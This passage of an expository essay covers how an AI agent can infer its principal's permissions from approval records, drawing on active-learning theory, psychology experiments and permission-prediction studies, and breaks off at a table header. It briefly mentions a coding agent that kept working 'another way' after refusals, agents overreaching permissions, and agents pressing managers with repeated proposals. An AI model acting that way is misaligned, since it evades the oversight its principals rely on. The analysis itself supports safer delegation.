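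The analogy holds in that an agent learns the principal's view only of the acts it proposes, but it fails for the same reason as the comparison with a bank that has to lend in order to learn. An agent that waits for the answer doesn't have to do the act, so it loses much less by exploring than the formula suggests. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, study a closer model, in which the learner gets feedback only when it declines to decide.

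In the original model, the learner also can't choose which apple comes next. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner see all *n* items in advance and take them in any order. They prove that when one of the candidate rules is exactly right, the number of mistakes must stay constant, grow no faster than log *n*, grow roughly with √*n*, or grow in proportion to *n*.

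Payments under a fixed limit belong to the constant case. The learner starts with the smallest invoice and works upward, and the first refusal shows that all larger invoices would be refused too, so it makes only one mistake. This is the slow climb from the table of refusals. It does well under apple tasting because there is no penalty for tasting a good apple, whereas each approval takes some of a manager's time.

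Suppose there are 100 kinds of act with 100 occasions each, and the manager permits only one kind. Trying each kind once may lead to 99 mistakes, and trying none means missing 100 permitted acts. Either way the loss is about 100, the square root of the 10,000 occasions. If the manager's answers could follow any pattern, no order of proposals helps, and the learner gets half of the items wrong on average.

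### The bias of questions near the boundary

An agent's approval rate is too high if it proposes only safe acts and too low if it searches for the boundary. After the ten spending questions, the assistant's approval rate for payments is 50%, but if 48 of the 50 payments it normally handles are under $300, the manager would approve 96% of them.

This bias does no harm if the manager really has a single limit, because the answers determine the limit however the assistant chose its questions. It matters when the assistant's rules only approximate what the manager wants. Suppose the assistant has 100 invoices between $50 and $300, 95 from known suppliers and 5 from new ones. The manager would approve the first group and refuse the second, but the assistant's rules depend only on the amount. The assistant asks about all 5 invoices from new suppliers and 5 of the others, and gets 5 approvals and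 5 refusals.

If an unwanted payment is ten times as bad as a needless question, these ten answers suggest that the assistant should keep asking, since paying all ten invoices would be as bad as 50 needless questions and asking about them would involve only 5. Over all 100 invoices, however, paying would still be as bad as 50 needless questions, while asking would involve 95. To correct for this, the assistant has to count each approval 19 times, because it asked about only one in 19 of the known suppliers.

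*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) builds this correction into the learner. When a case arrives, the learner calculates a probability *p*, asks about the case with that probability, and weights any answer by 1/*p*. This is inverse-probability weighting again, but the learner sets the probabilities itself, so the bias in its sample is known exactly, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out.

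If *p* never falls below some minimum, the learner eventually finds the best rule on its list, even if no rule fits perfectly. When the minimum is low, it may need many more answers than a learner that asks about everything. In the worst case, it needs 2/*p*² times as many, which is 200 times as many for a minimum of 10%.

Another version needs no minimum. The agent keeps the rules that fit the weighted answers almost as well as the best one, and asks more often about acts on which those rules' predictions differ more. It never asks about an act on which they all agree, since no answer could help it choose between them. The agent can therefore skip those acts without losing this guarantee, but the guarantee only covers the rules on its list. If every remaining rule forbids deletions, the agent will never ask about one and so won't find out if its manager welcomes them.

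Beygelzimer and colleagues tested a simple variant that trains ten decision trees on an initial batch of labeled data. It asks for a label more often when the trees disagree, and always with a probability of at least 10%. On five standard datasets, it used between 40% and 82% of the labels. Its error rate ranged from 3.1 percentage points lower than that of a learner with all the labels to 0.8 points higher.

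They also show that active learning saves fewer questions when the answers are inconsistent. To match a learner that sees all the answers, an active learner must ask a number of questions proportional to the error rate of the best rule. If even the best rule mispredicts 5% of a manager's answers, the agent must ask about a steady share of acts indefinitely.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, treat the case in which the learner picks from a fixed pool and never asks about the same item twice. Weights of 1/*p* alone no longer remove the bias, because each choice changes what is left in the pool. If the pool has *N* items, the learner will ask *M* questions, and it picks its *m*-th item with probability *q*, they give that item the weight

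1 + (*N* − *M*)/(*N* − *m*) · (1/((*N* − *m* + 1)*q*) − 1).

With 100 invoices and ten questions, the first invoice the assistant picks has a weight of 1 if its probability of being picked was 1%, as in a uniform random draw. The weight is about 0.27 if that probability was 5%, and about 1.9 if it was 0.5%.

These weights also require overlap. If an assistant's rule is wrong about all 250 deletions among its 1,000 acts and right about the rest, but the assistant never asks about deletions, it will estimate the rule's error rate at zero instead of 25%.

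Removing the bias doesn't always produce a better model. Farquhar and colleagues fitted straight lines to curved data and found that the weights greatly improved the fit, because a line is so inflexible that a few unusual points can tilt all of it. For neural networks that classified images, results with the weights were similar or slightly worse. A flexible network tends to fit its training data too closely, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Active learning selects hard cases, which makes the network look less accurate than it is. These two biases partly cancel out, so correcting only one of them can do harm.

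A developer who fits a single spending limit to an approval record should therefore use the weights, while one who trains a large network on the answers may do better without them. When the developer only wants to measure how often a finished rule is wrong, the weights usually help and have little downside. Few people use them, though. Farquhar and colleagues looked at 15 highly cited papers on active learning for images and found that only two mentioned the bias and neither corrected it.

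### Asking a mentor for help

The methods above assume that the learner can recover from any single mistake. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop this assumption. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error as well as larger disasters.

In their model, an agent faces a sequence of *T* situations. In each, it either chooses an action or asks a *mentor*, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities. Small risks compound, so an agent that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 situations has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor. Its *regret* is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe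 minus its own.

The agent also needs some way to apply the mentor's answers to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalization*, which means that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let *m*(*x*) be the mentor's action in situation *x*, and let *μ*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that action *y* avoids catastrophe there. Then for any two situations *x* and *x*′,

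|*μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − *μ*(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *x*′‖,

where ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the distance between the situations and *L* is a constant.

Even with this assumption, an agent that rarely asks has no general guarantee. If the number of questions grows more slowly than *T*, worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe the mentor would certainly have avoided.

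The proof divides the situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two possible actions is right, independently of the other sections. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million situations, *L* is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 0.005 percentage points of risk, and 0.0025 on average, but together they leave the agent with about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

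This result applies only if the agent has no safe default. An office assistant can usually avoid catastrophe by declining to act, without having to ask, though some work then goes undone.

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known family that a learner could master if no mistake were catastrophic. A family of spending limits qualifies if the amounts don't bunch too closely together. Under this requirement, regret and the share of situations in which the agent asks approach zero as *T* grows. The agent gives each candidate policy a weight, occasionally asks the mentor at random, and reduces the weight of policies that got the answer wrong. In other situations, it draws a policy according to the weights and finds the nearest situation in which the mentor took the action that this policy recommends. If that situation is too far away, it asks the mentor.

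The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the distance check limits how much risk each mistake adds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with a single feature and a million situations, the agent asks at random 10% of the time and makes about 100 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 0.0001 × *L* to the risk, so together they add at most about 0.01 × *L*.

The number of questions is harder to defend, because the same rough calculation gives a bound of 100,000, or about 278 hours at ten seconds each. With four features the bound is about 464,000, and the agent would need 10¹⁸ situations before the share fell to 10%. These are upper bounds for a method that assumes little about how the features matter. The search for a spending limit needed only ten questions because it assumed much more. As with the rectangle of meetings, stronger assumptions reduce the number of questions but lead to overreach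 if they are wrong. The theory also doesn't show whether real agents overreach less if they ask more often, which benchmarks would need to test.

Plaut and colleagues left open whether similar guarantees are possible when an action permanently changes the situations that follow. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives such a guarantee for a broad class of these problems, and the agent's questions again become rare over time. The paper extends local generalization to the effects of actions, so an action the mentor takes in one situation must have similar consequences in a nearby one.

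### How far one approval reaches

Under local generalization, an approval covers only situations within a distance of *τ*/*L*, where *τ* is the extra risk the agent can accept on a single act. For example, if each additional dollar raises the chance of irreparable harm by at most 0.01 percentage points and the agent can accept an extra 0.5 points, an approved payment of $150 covers payments of up to $200 that are otherwise alike. If the agent can accept only 0.05 points, the approval covers payments of up to $155.

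The reach also has to shrink as the agent does more without asking. If each of a hundred acts adds 0.5 percentage points of risk, the chance that at least one causes harm is 39%. In Plaut and colleagues' method, the permitted distance falls as the number of situations, *T*, rises. With one feature, it is 0.01 for 1,000 situations and 0.0001 for a million.

The agent has to measure distance from acts the principal has ruled on. If it treated a $200 payment it made without asking as a new approval, it could go on to $250 and then $300, even though the manager had never approved anything above $150. The method avoids this by adding a situation to its list only after asking the mentor.

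Local generalization limits the harm an act can do, but it doesn't show that the principal permits the act. If the manager has a firm limit of $150, a payment of $151 does little damage but is still overreach. Plaut and colleagues show that their guarantee is impossible if every departure from the mentor's choice counts as a catastrophe, because the agent must then make no mistakes at all. Local generalization therefore suits principals who care about consequences, but is a poor fit for legal or contractual limits, where any excess is a breach.

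Like the no-riskier rule, local generalization depends on which features the agent compares. If the agent compares only the text of tool calls, sending a file to a journalist may differ by only one word from sending it to a colleague. The method doesn't require knowing *L* or the underlying features, but it does require some way to measure distance. Plaut and colleagues suggest using a detector for unfamiliar inputs. If the detector doesn't flag the journalist as unfamiliar, the agent would send the file without asking.

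### Real and hypothetical questions

The assistant could avoid the search for a spending limit by asking, "What is the most I can pay without checking with you?" This takes one question instead of ten, and the manager doesn't have to refuse anything.

However, the manager may answer this question differently than they would a real proposal. They may imagine a familiar supplier and name $500, then hesitate over a $400 invoice from a company they have never heard of. Or they may name a low figure when nothing is at stake, but readily pay more when a supplier is waiting. The permitted set depends on what the manager would say about actual acts, so a general answer is only indirect evidence of it.

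An agent can avoid this problem by asking only about acts that come up in its work. The learner described by Beygelzimer and colleagues, for example, chooses among the cases that arrive and never invents its own. The search then takes longer, because the office assistant handles about 50 small payments in several months, and perhaps none of them will be close to $513. Made-up invoices would be faster, but presenting them as real would deceive the manager, and an approved one might get paid.

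The assistant can still use hypothetical answers to decide which real proposals to make. If the manager names $300, the assistant can ask about the first real invoice for about $280 and extend its permission only after the manager approves that invoice. A hypothetical "no" is enough reason to keep asking, because at worst the assistant asks some needless questions. A hypothetical "yes" may be enough for moving files to a trash folder, where a mistake takes a minute to reverse. For permanent deletion, the assistant should treat a "yes" only as a reason to propose the deletion when a real case comes up.

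## Experiments on people who learn a rule from examples they chose

Since 1960, psychologists have studied whether people who learn a rule from examples they pick themselves also try examples that their current guess excludes.

### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a simple rule. Each student wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason said whether each set fit. The students were to state the rule once they felt highly confident. The rule was "three numbers in increasing order".

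Most students started from a narrower idea, such as "numbers that go up in twos". They tried sets like 8, 10, 12, heard that these fit, and announced the wrong rule. On their first announcement, six students were right and 22 were wrong, while one student never announced a rule. The six who were right had tried eight sets on average, compared with fewer than four for the 22 who were wrong. Fifteen of those 22 never tried a set that conflicted with any reason they had given.

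Hearing that a rule was wrong helped some students. Thirteen announced exactly one wrong rule, and ten of these gave the right one next. But more than half the time, the first set a student tried after a wrong announcement still fit the rejected rule. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. Wason suggests that changing the description made them think they had changed the rule.

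A refusal doesn't correct a rule that is too narrow. A student who believes the rule is "numbers that go up in twos" expects a "no" for 6, 4, 2, so getting one doesn't change the belief. To eliminate that rule, the student needs a "yes" for a set it excludes, such as 1, 4, 9. Likewise, if an assistant believes it may only reply to colleagues, a refused request to delete something is consistent with that belief and doesn't correct it.

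Wason considered whether the students expected a single right answer because they knew number-series puzzles from intelligence tests. That might explain a first mistake, but nine students announced at least one more wrong rule after learning that several rules could fit. He notes that in real life no authority tells people whether their conclusions are right. An agent, however, can describe its rule to the principal and ask whether it is right.

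### When positive tests can fail

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call the students' approach a *positive test strategy*, which means testing cases one expects to fit the rule. They list several later experiments in which people mostly did the same, though people test more widely when they have plenty of tries and no pressure to decide quickly.

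Klayman and Ha argue that testing examples one expects to fit the guessed rule is often reasonable, and that Wason's task makes this strategy look worse than it is. Whether such tests reveal that the guess is wrong depends on how the guessed rule relates to the true one.

| Assistant's rule | What the manager permits | Proposing acts the rule allows | Proposing acts the rule excludes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
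| Replies to colleagues (too narrow) | Any reply | Always approved | Sometimes approved, which exposes the error |
| Any reply (too wide) | Replies to colleagues | Sometimes refused, which exposes the error | Always refused |
| Replies to colleagues (partly right) | Short replies | Sometimes refused, which exposes the error | Sometimes approved, which exposes the error |
| Any reply (correct) | Any reply | Always approved | Always refused |

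An assistant that proposes only acts its rule allows will get an unbroken run of approvals if the rule is correct or too narrow. It can also get one with a rule that is too wide, if it proposes only the safest acts the rule allows. Suppose the office assistant's rule is "anything in the office", and it works for Manager B, who would refuse on 29% of the 1,000 occasions. If the assistant drew its proposals at random from everything the rule allows, Manager B would very probably refuse one of the first ten, but she refused none of the 300 it selected. A run of approvals is therefore evidence against a rule being too wide only if the proposals cover the full range of acts the rule allows.

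The choice of test also depends on which error matters more. In Klayman and Ha's examples, a personnel director who fears hiring incompetent people should check the applicants judged competent, while a doctor who fears missing cases of a contagious disease should check the people who tested negative. Overreach is like hiring an incompetent applicant, because the agent's rule allows an act it should exclude. To find such errors, the agent has to propose acts that its rule allows, including unusual ones, before it starts doing them without asking. Proposing acts that the rule excludes exposes the other error, asking when it doesn't need to. The usual lesson from Wason's experiment, that people should test cases they expect to fail, is therefore good advice for extending permission but does little to prevent overreach.

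Klayman and Ha also work out which kind of test is more likely to expose an error of either sort. Let *t* be the share of acts the manager permits, *h* the share the rule allows, and *b* the share in both. A random act that the rule allows is refused with probability

(*h* − *b*)/*h*,

and a random act that the rule excludes is approved with probability

(*t* − *b*)/(1 − *h*).

If the rule is about the right size, *h* equals *t* and the numerators are the same. Testing allowed acts is then more likely to expose an error when *h* is below one half. Klayman and Ha think most hypotheses concern minorities, such as stars with planets or people with a certain disease.

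For an agent, whether proposals from inside or outside its rule are more likely to expose an error depends on which acts are counted. Suppose the manager permits 10% of everything the assistant's tools can do, the rule also allows 10%, and 8% is in both. A proposal from inside the rule then exposes an error 20% of the time, and one from outside only 2% of the time. Among the 1,000 occasions in the assistant's actual job, Manager B permits 71%. If the rule also allows 71% and 66% is in both, a proposal from inside exposes an error 7% of the time, and one from outside 17%. In both examples, the rule allows as much as the manager permits. A conservative rule deliberately allows less, so if its assumptions hold, proposals from inside it never expose an error.

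Another finding in Klayman and Ha's analysis suggests a way around the problem. In a 1980 experiment, Tweney and colleagues labeled each set of numbers "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". People then looked for two rules, tested each with examples they expected to fit, and solved the task much more often. A developer could have the agent learn a rule for "acts the manager wants to be asked about", instead of treating these acts as whatever falls outside the rule for permitted acts. If the agent guesses that this rule covers anything that removes data, it can test the guess by asking whether the manager wants to be asked before it empties the spam folder.

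The other way to test a rule is to start from a case whose answer is already known. Epidemiologists do this when they check whether patients with a disease have the suspected risk factors. Similarly, when the manager tells the assistant to issue a refund, the assistant can check whether its rule would have allowed that refund. If not, the rule may be too narrow, and the assistant has learned this without having to ask the manager.

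### The size principle

Suppose a narrow rule covers 10 acts, and a wide rule covers the same 10 and 90 more. The record contains three approved acts, all among the 10 that both rules cover, so both rules fit the record. Whether the approvals favor either rule depends on how those three acts got into the record.

If someone who knows the true rule draws each example at random from the acts it covers, the chance of getting these three in order is

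(1/10)³ = 1/1,000 under the narrow rule, and

(1/100)³ = 1/1,000,000 under the wide one.

The examples therefore favor the narrow rule by 1,000 to 1. If the wide rule were true, all three examples would be very unlikely to fall among the same 10 acts. In general, *n* examples favor the narrower of two rules by the ratio of the rules' sizes raised to the power *n*. Psychologists call this the *size principle*, and call drawing examples from the true rule *strong sampling*.

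In *weak sampling*, the learner picks the acts and someone else says whether each one fits. Let *g* be the chance that the learner picks these three. Both rules allow all three, so the chance of this record is *g* × 1 under either rule. The ratio is 1, so the examples are not evidence for either rule. A learner who began by thinking the rules equally likely should now be 99.9% sure of the narrow rule under strong sampling, but still 50% sure of it under weak sampling.

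An agent that chooses its own proposals is in the second position. Its choices may depend on its training, its tools and all the manager's earlier answers, but these are the same under either rule as long as the answers so far have been the same. The ratio therefore remains 1 after 300 approvals if all 300 acts fall within the narrow rule. The approvals don't show whether the manager permits the other 90 acts or only the first 10. Conservative generalization, which extends permission only as far as every consistent rule allows, is a precaution for such an agent and doesn't imply that the narrow rule is the true one.

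At a probability of 50%, the assistant should still ask before doing any of the 90 acts, since even replying to a colleague required about 97%. The proposal is worth making because it has an even chance of approval and the answer would show which rule is true. An agent that wrongly applied the size principle would put the chance at 0.1% and might never ask.

Some entries in a record come from the principal. A manager who says "pay this invoice" has chosen the example, though from the jobs that needed doing and not at random from everything they would permit. A user who saves "don't ask again" for three out of 40 approved commands has also made a choice, which may be evidence about the other 37. *g* can also fail to cancel if the agent knows something about the principal's wishes that the record omits. In the earlier refund example, the assistant's choices contained information about which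 clients the manager valued, but a later reader of the record couldn't recover it.

### Examples chosen by a teacher or by the learner

In 2007, Xu and Tenenbaum tested whether people notice this difference. Lewis and Frank describe the experiment and repeat it five times in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*. Participants saw a set of unfamiliar objects and learned a made-up word such as "wug" from three examples. The objects belonged to broad categories defined by shape, each containing narrower categories. In one condition, a teacher who knew the word picked all three examples. In the other, the teacher picked one and the learner picked two more, which the teacher confirmed. In both conditions, all three examples came from the same narrow category. Participants then said which other objects were wugs.

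If people follow the size principle, they should keep to the narrow category when the teacher chose the examples, and extend the word more readily when they chose the examples themselves. The results below use Cohen's *d*, which measures the difference between the conditions in standard deviations, and 0.5 counts as medium.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Setting | *d* (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
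| Xu and Tenenbaum, adults | 14 | in person | 1.49 (0.01 to 2.97) |
| Xu and Tenenbaum, children | 24 | in person | 1.21 (0.19 to 2.23) |
| Replication 1 | 195 | online | 0.17 (−0.17 to 0.51) |
| Replication 2 | 90 | online | 0.33 (−0.22 to 0.88) |
| Replication 3 | 31 | in person | 0.45 (−0.38 to 1.28) |
| Replication 4 | 140 | online | 0.59 (0.15 to 1.03) |
| Replication 5 | 347 | online | 0.71 (0.43 to 0.99) |

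All seven differences go in the predicted direction. Lewis and Frank's pooled estimate is 0.53, about a third of the original figure for adults. It implies that the odds of extending the word to the broad category were about 2.6 times as high when the learner had chosen the examples, compared with about 15 times in the original adult result. The last two replications used objects that looked more alike within each narrow category, which may have strengthened the effect, but Lewis and Frank warn against explaining the differences between experiments by any single change.

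Lewis and Frank's replications also excluded many participants, analyzing 803 of the 1,185 people recruited. The excluded group included 134 learners who, when asked to find more wugs, picked at least one object outside the narrow category. Excluding them kept the examples identical across conditions, but it meant the results describe only learners who chose examples close to the first one. Most self-proposing agents probably choose the same way.

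Other experiments found that people respond to how examples are chosen or presented, but not consistently. *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization* (Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2010) reports that even infants adjust their generalizations when they see how someone drew the examples. *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006) reports that adults followed the size principle more often when the instructions made strong sampling explicit, though not consistently. Spencer, Perone and colleagues (2011) found that people inferred a narrow meaning from several similar examples when they saw them together, but not when they saw them one after another. A manager who answers prompts one at a time may therefore form a different impression from one who reads the whole record at once.

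People usually extend a property further if dissimilar cases share it. Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019), in *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, found that this effect depends on people believing that a helpful agent selected the cases. If a manager who wants to explain their wishes picks three replies about meetings, the lack of variety suggests that only such replies are welcome. If the assistant picked them, the lack of variety shows only what the assistant tends to propose. Varied approvals are useful in both cases because each one eliminates any candidate rule that would forbid it.

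### When people know about the filter

In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) studied samples from which a known filter had removed some cases. In their first experiment, 100 students imagined exploring an island to find out which animals had "plaxium blood". All the students saw 20 small birds that had it. Half read that the explorers had time to test only small birds, which the researchers call a *category frame*. The other half read that the sample contained only animals that had passed a screening test for plaxium, a *property frame*. The students then judged whether other animals, from a sparrow to a lizard, would have plaxium blood.

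Lizards could not have appeared in the sample under the category frame, so their absence is no evidence of whether they have plaxium. Under the property frame, a lizard with plaxium could have appeared, so the absence of lizards suggests that they don't have it. In all four of the paper's main experiments, people extended the property less under the property frame.

The researchers model this with a function *S* that equals 1 for cases that can get through the filter and 0 for the others. In the office assistant example, 700 of the 1,000 occasions are replies. Suppose the manager permits either replies only or everything, and the record shows 20 approvals, all for replies. If the assistant proposed acts of every kind at random and stored only the approvals, this record would be certain under "replies only". Under "everything", its chance would be 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, so the record would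 favor the narrower rule by about 1,250 to 1. If the assistant proposed only replies, the record would be certain under both rules and favor neither.

The first case corresponds to the property frame and the second to the category frame. The office assistant is in the second case because it has never proposed a deletion. A system that drops refusals and also proposes only safe acts applies both filters, and the lack of deletions in its record is equally uninformative.

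Half of the students in each group also saw five other animals without plaxium. These counterexamples should matter most under the category frame, where people otherwise have no reason to think that other animals lack plaxium. As the model predicted, the difference between the frames shrank. A few refused proposals from outside the usual range would give an agent the same kind of evidence, but another 20 approved replies would not.

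People can also correct for the filter after seeing the sample. *Changing your mind about the data* (Hayes, Pham and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments with similar materials. In the first, the explanation of the filter affected people's conclusions whether they read it before or after the sample. In the other two, the researchers withdrew the first explanation and gave the opposite one, and people based their answers on the new explanation. Ransom and colleagues (2022) had found that explanations given after the sample had little effect. Their examples were rocks on an invented planet, and Hayes and colleagues suggest that people may have been too busy learning the unfamiliar categories.

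People often correct only partly for filtered data. *Censor Detection* (Hayes, Connor Desai and Kemp, 2021) compared people's estimates from such data with several models. A model that averaged people's prior beliefs with the observed sample matched their estimates better than one that fully allowed for the filter, although the averaging model failed when there were few observations. People allowed for the missing data partly by falling back on what they already believed. A manager who already trusts the assistant could therefore read more into 300 approvals than they support.

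### Avoidance after a bad outcome

A learner can also become too cautious. In *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004) had people play a computer game with beans of different shapes and patterns. Some beans gave the player energy and others took it away, and a player could learn what a bean did only by eating it. Players learned the bad beans better than the good ones. A player who wrongly believed a bean was good would eat it and find out, but one who wrongly believed it was bad would avoid it and keep the belief.

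Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The Limits of Learning*, call such stable false beliefs learning traps. In their experiments, a combination of features made something harmful, but many people concluded that a single feature was enough. They then avoided a whole group of mostly harmless cases, so they never saw the outcomes that would have corrected them. The trap persisted even when the researchers changed the task in ways they expected to help.

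The arithmetic is similar for an agent that stops proposing a kind of act after its first refusal. Suppose the manager approves 90% of refunds, depending on the details. The agent will probably give up on refunds within ten proposals, since the chance of at least one refusal is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, although the manager wants most of them. If the manager refuses 90% of refunds, the agent also gives up, but correctly, so the mistakes that remain are all needless avoidance.

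The analogy has limits because a player who tries a doubtful bean risks losing energy, whereas an agent that proposes a doubtful refund risks only a refusal. The agent can therefore correct a mistaken belief about its permissions with less risk, by asking again when the details differ or after some time has passed. It should also record why the manager refused. A refusal because the client had already been paid has little bearing on the next refund. But if the agent keeps proposing something the manager has clearly ruled out, it puts pressure on the manager, who may eventually approve it out of fatigue.

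A refusal can also make an agent stop asking for permission rather than avoid the act. In an interview reported by Salerno and colleagues, the coding agent that stopped asking after several refusals continued its work another way. This can't happen in the laboratory games, because the game records every bean a player eats.

### Acts that nobody mentioned

People also seem to infer a default for cases that no rule covers. *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017) discusses experiments in which participants learned a few rules of an unfamiliar system and then judged an act that none of the rules mentioned. They tended to think the act was allowed if they had learned prohibitions, and forbidden if they had learned permissions.

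This makes sense if the teacher is trying to be helpful, because a helpful teacher would list whichever is shorter, the forbidden actions or the allowed ones. A list of forbidden actions is therefore evidence that most other actions are allowed, and vice versa.

An approval record looks like a list of permissions because of what the agent asked, not because the manager decided to state permissions. If an agent asks only about replies, a manager who would allow nearly everything and one who would allow very little both leave a list of approvals. A person reading that list might assume that everything else is forbidden. That default would be safe, but the form of the record doesn't justify it.

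The opposite default is more dangerous. A user may give a coding agent three prohibitions, such as a ban on sending files outside the company. If the agent concludes that everything else is allowed, it will overreach when it meets an action the user didn't think of. The user may have written each ban in response to a particular scare, without trying to list everything the agent shouldn't do. ConLeash, the permission system that offers several scopes for each approval, avoids this inference by asking the user about any call that no rule covers.

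### From the laboratory to agents

Some of these results are mathematical and hold for any learner, whether a student or a program. Testing only cases that a narrow rule allows can never show that the rule is too narrow. When two rules both fit the examples the learner chose, those examples don't favor the narrower rule.

We can't use the six successes out of 29 or the effect of 0.53 to predict how often an agent will misread its own record. The figures come from students and online volunteers who worked for less than an hour on made-up words, number rules and imaginary animals. In Wason's task, the experimenter always answered correctly and the true rule was fixed. A language model may have learned human habits of reasoning from text, or its developers may have trained it to be more or less cautious than people are.

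The experiments apply more directly to the people who supervise agents. A manager who looks at 300 approvals and decides to stop requiring prompts is generalizing from a filtered sample, much as the students did with their 20 birds. The students' conclusions depended on what they read about how the sample arose, and participants in the 2024 experiments could use such an explanation even after they had seen the sample. A system that reports the approval count could therefore add that the assistant has proposed two payments and no deletions. These experiments did not test whether this would change managers' decisions, since none involved permissions with real consequences.

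Developers can run the same tests on agents. They could give an agent three approvals and tell it either that the manager volunteered the three acts as examples or that the agent proposed them itself. If the agent's estimate for the other 90 acts is the same in both cases, it is ignoring how the examples were chosen.

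## Studies that predict permission decisions from earlier ones

Researchers have built several systems that learn from people's past permission decisions and predict new ones. Such a system's score depends on who chose the cases and how many of the answers were refusals.

| Data | Who chose the cases | Decisions | Refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests on Android phones | Apps made the requests, and the phone sampled them | 4,224 | 60% |
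| Scenarios with AI agents | Researchers | 7,563 | 31% |
| Access logs of organisations | People who wanted access | varies by log | under 5% |
| The office assistant | The assistant | 300 | 0% |

A program that always predicts "yes" would be correct for 40% of the Android requests and 100% of the office assistant's proposals. A high accuracy score therefore means little unless the study also reports the share of refusals.

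### Requests on Android phones

Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues studied 131 people who used modified Android phones for about a month each in early 2016, in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*. Once a day, the phone picked a request an app had just made for sensitive data, such as location or text messages, and asked the owner whether they would have allowed it. The phone was more likely to pick frequent combinations of app, data type and visibility (whether the owner could tell that the app was running), and it asked about each combination at most three times.

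The owners wanted to block 60% of the requests, but they knew their answers had no effect on the apps. Wijesekera and colleagues expect that people would refuse less often if a refusal could break an app they wanted to use.

Older versions of Android allowed everything once the user had installed an app. That policy matched only 25% of the median participant's answers. Newer versions ask the first time an app requests a type of data and reuse the answer, which matched 84%. This works well for the 53% of participants who nearly always allowed or nearly always refused. For the rest, the first answer was right only 64% of the time, because they also considered the circumstances. Someone may share their location with a map app while it is giving directions, but not when it is running in the background.

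The researchers trained a classifier on the type of data, the app's visibility, the time of day and the owner's earlier refusal rates for similar requests. It learned first from the other participants' answers and then also from the owner's answer to the first request of each new combination. After 12 of these answers, its median accuracy was 96.8%, and the error rate fell from about 15% to 3%. A simpler version that kept learning as answers arrived scored 93.8% on the last fifth of the data.

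A version of the classifier with 92% accuracy wrongly granted 4.2% of all requests, compared with 10% under the policy of reusing the first answer. The researchers consider wrongly granting a request more serious than wrongly denying one, because a person can still grant access later but can't take back data that an app already has.

### Why sampled requests reveal more refusals

Apps request data for their own purposes, whether or not the owner is likely to agree, and the phone selected requests to prompt for without using the likely answer. The 4,224 prompts therefore produced about 2,535 refusals. If the phone had prompted only for requests with at least a 95% chance of approval, it would have collected at most 211 refusals on average.

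We can measure the difference in bits. If all we know beforehand is that the owner refuses a share *q* of requests, the average information in one answer is

*H*(*q*) = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂(1 − *q*).

The entropy of a yes-or-no permission decision is 0.97 bits at a refusal rate of 60%, 0.29 bits at 5% and 0.08 bits at 1%. An agent with a 5% refusal rate therefore has to ask more than three times as many questions to learn as much as an agent with a 60% rate.

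About 58% of the prompts appeared while the owner could tell that the app was running, and the others appeared while it was out of sight. The classifier also needed answers to both kinds to learn that visibility affects the owner's decisions. An agent that requested the owner's location only while a map was open might have every request approved, and could never discover that the owner objects to background tracking.

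Sampling prompts by frequency also leaves few examples of rare requests. Wi-Fi networks, location and reading text messages accounted for 94% of the prompts. Across all 131 people, only about 33 prompts concerned call logs and 23 concerned browser history. The 96.8% figure is therefore very weak evidence of how well the classifier handles rare requests.

### Scenarios with AI agents

Wu and colleagues asked 205 participants to imagine training a personal assistant. Each answered 20 permission questions, drawn from 65 scenarios that a language model had drafted and the researchers had reviewed. The scenarios covered eight areas of life, from entertainment to finance. For each piece of data a tool would receive, the participant chose "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share".

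In a quarter of the questions, the researchers added data that the task didn't need, and more participants refused as a result. When all the data was necessary, 68% of participants chose "never share" at least once, compared with 79% when some of it wasn't. But when participants thought unnecessary data was necessary, they shared it 78% of the time. An approval can therefore mean that the person trusted the agent's judgment about what the task required.

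When participants correctly recognised that a task needed the data, they agreed to share it 89% of the time, but for more than half of those approvals they wanted the agent to ask again next time. A person can approve an action every time and still want to be asked, so an agent that stores only "approved" will overestimate what it can do without asking.

Wu and colleagues' prediction test leaves this problem out because it counts only "always" and "never" answers. They also excluded participants who gave such answers in fewer than five scenarios, which left 5,244 grants and 2,319 refusals from 181 people. By their description, the test also omits data that the tasks didn't need, although asking for such data is an obvious way for an agent to overreach.

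Their predictor is a language model that takes as input the person's earlier decisions, the likely choices of similar users, and facts about the person such as age and attitude to privacy. They tested it on scenarios they had held back. In the table below, "wrongly granted" is a share of the participants' refusals, and "wrongly withheld" is a share of their grants.

| Earlier queries from the same person | Accuracy | Wrongly granted | Wrongly withheld |
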